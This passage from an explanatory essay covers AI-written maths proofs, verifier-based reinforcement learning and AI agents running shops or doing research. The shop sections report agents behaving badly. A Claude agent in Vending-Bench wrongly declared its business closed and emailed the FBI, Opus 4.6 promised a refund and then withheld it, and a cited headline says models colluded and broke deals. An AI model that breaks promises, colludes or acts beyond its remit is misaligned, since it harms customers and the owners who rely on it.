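| OpenAI's October manuscripts | 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs | Varies, and OpenAI warns that those without Lean proofs could contain errors |

Confirming that a proof is correct does not explain why the theorem is true. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Until people understand these proofs, it will be hard to judge how original they are.

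### Reinforcement learning with a checker

A checker can also train a model, not only test its finished work. DeepSeek published a detailed example in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. In the simplest version, called R1-Zero, the researchers began with a base model and gave it no worked examples of reasoning during this stage. They trained it as follows:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer.
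2. It writes a group of different solutions, such as 16.
3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs tests if the problem is about code. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with a small extra reward for following the required format.
4. The program compares each solution's reward with the group's average.
5. Training makes every token in the better solutions more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely.
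6. The model moves on to other problems, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

If *r_i* is the reward for solution *i*, the strength of the adjustment depends on:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. R1-Zero's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although no one had given it examples of doing so during this stage.

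This checker tests only the answer, so it rewards a mistaken argument that happens to end with the right number. Lean can check the whole argument, and DeepMind used it to train AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems.

The method also requires the model to solve a problem at least occasionally. If all 16 solutions are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about the mathematics from them. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce a correct solution in only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16. This dependence on existing success led researchers to ask whether the training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

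### Does the training add ability?

To study this, researchers use a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Imagine a test with two problems. A base model solves the first 20 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time but never solves the second. The average scores are:

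| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for getting a single answer, but the base model is better when someone can make 100 attempts and has a checker to find the right one.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The base models could solve nearly every problem the trained ones could. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training methods make a model more likely to use successful lines of reasoning it already had, while narrowing the range it tries. Learning from a stronger model's solutions,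 by contrast, could add new ones.

Lucky guesses may exaggerate the base models' success. Answers in the school competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have about a 64 per cent chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found correct reasoning in most cases. Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied with a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By that measure, the trained model they studied stayed ahead of its base model on the school competition, however many attempts they allowed. Another model judged the reasoning, so some of those judgements may be wrong.

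Mingjie Liu and others at Nvidia argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original had failed at every attempt. In mathematics, where the original was already strong, the gains were smaller, and on some tests the range of problems the model could solve shrank. These results are compatible with those of the earlier studies, since training may improve the skills a model already has and also add new ones.

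The distinction between gaining a new ability and making an existing one more reliable is less useful for long proofs. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which is far too many to run. If practice raises the success rate to 99 per cent per step, the model will complete the proof 37 per cent of the time. The base model already had this ability only in the sense that the proof was a possible sequence of tokens.

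None of these studies tested the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, and OpenAI's announcement does not describe the model's training, so we can't tell how much of its success came from reading mathematics and how much from practice. Yue's results give more support to the argument that the ability comes from text, because they suggest that a base model can already find many correct solutions but needs a checker to identify them.

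### Do the proofs only recombine known ideas?

The objection that language models only rearrange what mathematicians wrote is largely right about the unit-distance proof, because nearly every ingredient was in print. Many admired human proofs also rearrange existing ideas, and if a proof needed new ingredients to be original, most published mathematics would not qualify. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, compares the result to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, both short and clever solutions to well-known problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in a new arrangement.

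Gowers suggests measuring a proof's originality by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, regardless of where its ingredients came from. A hint that points to a well-known method counts for less than one that points somewhere surprising. For the unit-distance problem, he thinks an expert could reconstruct most of the proof from a few short hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem would need many more, because it brought several unexpected ideas into geometry. On this measure, recombination and originality differ by degree, and the model's proof ranks below the best human work but above routine research.

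Another sign of a new idea is that people use it to solve other problems. Around 1830, Évariste Galois studied the symmetries of an equation's solutions to determine which equations can be solved by radicals. Mathematicians developed his approach into group theory, which they now use throughout mathematics. The unit-distance construction may lead number theorists to other geometric problems, but it does not provide a general theory of that kind. It also would not meet the Einstein Test, which requires a new theory.

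The Riemann proof is a harder case because nobody has understood it well enough to say whether it contains a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prized the problem because they were fairly sure it would require one or the other. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited by Torres, thinks Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which could fit either possibility.

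An OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, so it gives a clearer view of what a model can do by recombining existing work. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. The prize problem also requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten thinks that part has no comparable work to build on, and guesses that a solution is far off. If a model solved it soon, it would be much harder to argue that models only recombine what people have already done.

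Models have also had help choosing what to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom's test used questions posed by Erdős, and they point out that finding the right question is often harder than answering it. Most human mathematicians also work on other people's questions, so this does not show that the models' proofs lack originality. But a test made of existing conjectures cannot measure how well a model finds questions of its own.

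## A language model running a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude in charge of a small office shop to see how it would cope. The statement of a mathematical problem contains nearly everything a solver needs to know about the task, but a shopkeeper also has to know things like what the staff promised a customer last week, whether the kitchen has a stove, and how much profit the owner would give up to keep people happy.

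### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. It was told to make a profit from a starting sum and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices, talk to customers on Slack, and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The staff also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so the agent had tools for keeping notes on things like its cash flow.

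The agent found suppliers of unusual goods, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and refused orders for sensitive items. But the shop lost money. After one employee requested a tungsten cube as a joke, others started ordering them too. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the shop had changed by December of that year. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither specially trained to run a shop. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

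Anthropic found that making the agent follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, it had often quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery date straight away. Now it had to research both first, so its prices were higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it started, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. The copies of Claude that reviewed each other's code for Bun carried the same risk.

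Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of these. The shop was still easy to exploit. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a version of it, and according to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke.

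### A simulated vending machine

Unlike a real office shop, a simulated one can be run many times. For *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, gave each of nine models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. Each model had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. It had five runs of up to 2,000 messages each. It could read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes.

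| | Average final worth | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

The person played for five hours and got through 67 simulated days, about half Sonnet's average, so the totals exaggerate Sonnet's lead. Sonnet still earned more per day, but was much less reliable.

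Most of the failures began when the model wrongly assumed the goods had arrived on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. When it tried to stock the machine, it got an error message. A person would probably have checked again later, but in one run, Sonnet declared the business closed. When the $2 daily fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime.

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports final balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. No one has tested that estimate with real players, but if it is right, Opus 4.6 made 13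 per cent of that amount.

Later models have done better, though not in order of their general ability. Slides from a talk by Andon Labs, published by AI Engineer (2026), rank Claude Opus 4.7 first and the generally stronger Claude Fable 5 behind GPT-5.5. In a version of the simulation where the models' machines competed for the same customers, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Because of that competition, the score is not comparable with those from the other version.

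### A gift shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real gift shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs, according to Fortune (2026). etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and using Claude had cost about the same.

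The real loss was probably larger. Rent is $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). If the budget covered every expense, the shop spent just under $60,000, including $57,500 on rent and Claude. That leaves less than $2,500, too little to pay two full-time workers for five months, even before buying stock, so Andon Labs presumably paid some of the bills separately.

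The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, is not profitable either. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. A new shop under a human manager may also lose money in its first months, and neither experiment has a comparison shop, so the details of the mistakes are more informative than the losses.

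### Why the shops went wrong

An agent makes some mistakes because nobody has written down the facts it needs. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs in the café's first week, although the café has no stove, which anyone standing in the kitchen would have noticed. Tools can supply such facts, as Project Vend's inventory list did with the cost of each item, but only if someone has foreseen that the agent will need them. Each new shop has its own unwritten facts, so better models will not remove the problem unless they also get better at asking questions or looking around.

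Other mistakes come from forgetting. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy when the shop opened, then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna found the policy and recommended dismissing the worker only after staff at Andon Labs told it to search its memory. The tracking system and reminders in Project Vend were meant to prevent such lapses, but Luna's case shows that storing information is not enough if the model doesn't look it up.

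An agent can also pursue its stated goal in a way its owner would not want. In Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then withheld it because "every dollar matters". It had been instructed to make a profit, but not to keep its promises. In Stockholm, Mona noticed in the summer that some pastries went unsold and stopped ordering fresh food altogether. By November the only food on sale was a wrapped chocolate ball, and a barista said that lunchtime customers were walking out, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but that did not solve the problem, and a more capable model may even pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

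Anthropic suspects that many of Project Vend's losses came from training the model to be a helpful assistant. The agent gave away a tungsten cube and handed out discount codes to people who asked. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced it would end the codes, but within days it was offering them again. It may have forgotten its decision or given in to the next request.

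Stricter prompts reduced the discounts, but newer models are still lenient in other ways. Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. In July 2026, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, it recorded "no issue" after a worker opened the shop 91 minutes late. Yet Opus 4.6 refused to pay a refund it had promised, so a model's generosity depends on its instructions and situation as well as its assistant training.

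In several errors that fit none of these causes, the model probably had the knowledge it needed but did not use it. In Project Vend's first phase, a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said it would keep the request in mind. In the second phase, both agents were ready to fix January's onion price in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A mandatory check before each purchase or contract might catch mistakes like these, as one did with pricing mistakes in Project Vend.

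### Parameters, context window and notes

An agent's information can be in three places, and it is lost from each in a different way:

| | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | What the model learned in training | Until developers train the model again |
| Context window | The text the model reads before each action, such as instructions, messages and results | Until the harness removes or summarises it |
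| Notes | Whatever the agent has saved in files or databases | Indefinitely, but a note has no effect unless the agent reads it |

Luna's parameters included general knowledge of attendance policies. While Luna was writing its own policy, the text was in the context window. Months later the policy existed only as a note. For a note to affect a later decision, the agent must write down the right thing, find it at the right time and act on it:

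$$P(\text{used})=P(\text{written})\times P(\text{found}\mid\text{written})\times P(\text{applied}\mid\text{found})$$

If a note must pass through three steps to be useful, and each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the note is useful only 73 per cent of the time. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business but never retrieved it. The human player wrote down a few things that would be useful later, such as suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

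### Patel's saxophone student

People not only take notes on a job but also get better at it with practice. In a June essay, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that the lack of such continual learning is the main reason language models have not replaced more office workers. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten. A human editor might start no better but would improve, whereas he had no way to make the models improve.

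Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong. However good the instructions become, no student will learn to play. He accepts that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a paragraph of an essay himself, a model's suggestions for the next one improved, but the model lost that understanding when the session ended. A written summary can preserve some of it, but he expects summaries to work badly outside software. Even in software, Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

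The saxophone example suits his argument because playing it is partly a physical skill. An attendance policy or a supplier's price, by contrast, is easy to write down in a note. Editing a podcast is in between, since an editor can write down some of a client's preferences but recognises others only when a passage sounds wrong.

In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the way models learn differs from human learning only in degree. He thought that people at work mostly notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same. Models are worse than people at judging their own results and learn less from each example, but both abilities are improving. He also thought it plausible that continual learning would come mainly from better use of the context window. Anthropic similarly expected longer contexts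 and better tools to fix many of Project Vend's failures.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does. In an update that December, he predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that learning on the job at a human level might take another five to ten years.

### Can notes replace learning?

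Vending-Bench 2 provides some evidence that language models can run a business on their own. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run but has a context limit of 69,000, so only about a thousandth of its output fits in context at any time. With notes and reminders, Opus 4.6 still turned $500 into $8,017 over a simulated year, so a model can have enough memory to stay profitable in a simple business whose rules do not change.

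*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers at Epoch AI had leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, play a complex board game repeatedly and write down what they learned. The models had not improved after 30 attempts. Their notes preserved lessons from one game to the next, but either the lessons were poor or the models could not use them to play better.

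A larger context window does not guarantee better performance either. When Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, it did worse with the larger ones. Across the nine models in the original Vending-Bench, the correlation between when the window filled up and when sales stopped was only 0.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its window filled. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones handle long texts better, but the results suggest that running out of context was not the main cause of the early failures.

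### Two research papers

Kirgis and colleagues' own study, from July 2026, tested agents on a job with much less explicit goals than shopkeeping. They gave the agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables differ from its training data. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training.

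The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for using the model, computing power for experiments, and web access. They could send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except that the researchers had to fix a fault in the harness. They rented and repaired computing systems, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the researchers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the other a 1.

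Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had first tried, and abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the required kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called its conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

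### Why did the authors reject them?

The agents' own AI reviewer identified many of the faults that the authors later criticised, and it never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. However, the AI reviewer listed serious and trivial faults together, and usually gave a "weak reject" where the authors gave a clear reject. The agents may therefore have been unable to distinguish the most important criticisms from the rest.

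Forgetting explains some of the failures. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration and length early on but later broke them, and both papers were too long for the conference. However, a software fault forced the researchers to reset one agent's context 14 times and the other's only five, and the papers failed in similar ways. If lost context were the main cause, the agent with fewer resets should have done noticeably better, although two runs are too few to be sure.

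More time or money would probably not have helped much. Both agents left over half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake by spending the whole sum in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

Unwritten context remains a plausible part of the explanation. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months and knew what other specialists would find convincing, which is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. The agents had only the question, the published literature and a review form. The task may also have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing.

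Kirgis and colleagues mainly blame poor judgment and a lack of creative problem solving, though some of them prefer to describe the failure as getting locked into an early belief. Poor judgment fits the evidence best, since the agents had the criticisms and the resources to act on them. But the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest available model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted it from this kind of research.

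Further experiments could separate the explanations. An expert could rank the AI reviewer's criticisms by importance and return them to the agent. If the next paper was much better, the agent had lacked a sense of priorities. If it again only added qualifications, the agent probably could not think of a better approach. Researchers could also give one agent the original authors' notes on what specialists in the field find convincing, and see whether it outperformed an agent without them. Giving a capable person from outside the field the same question and six days would show how much of the difficulty came from the test itself.
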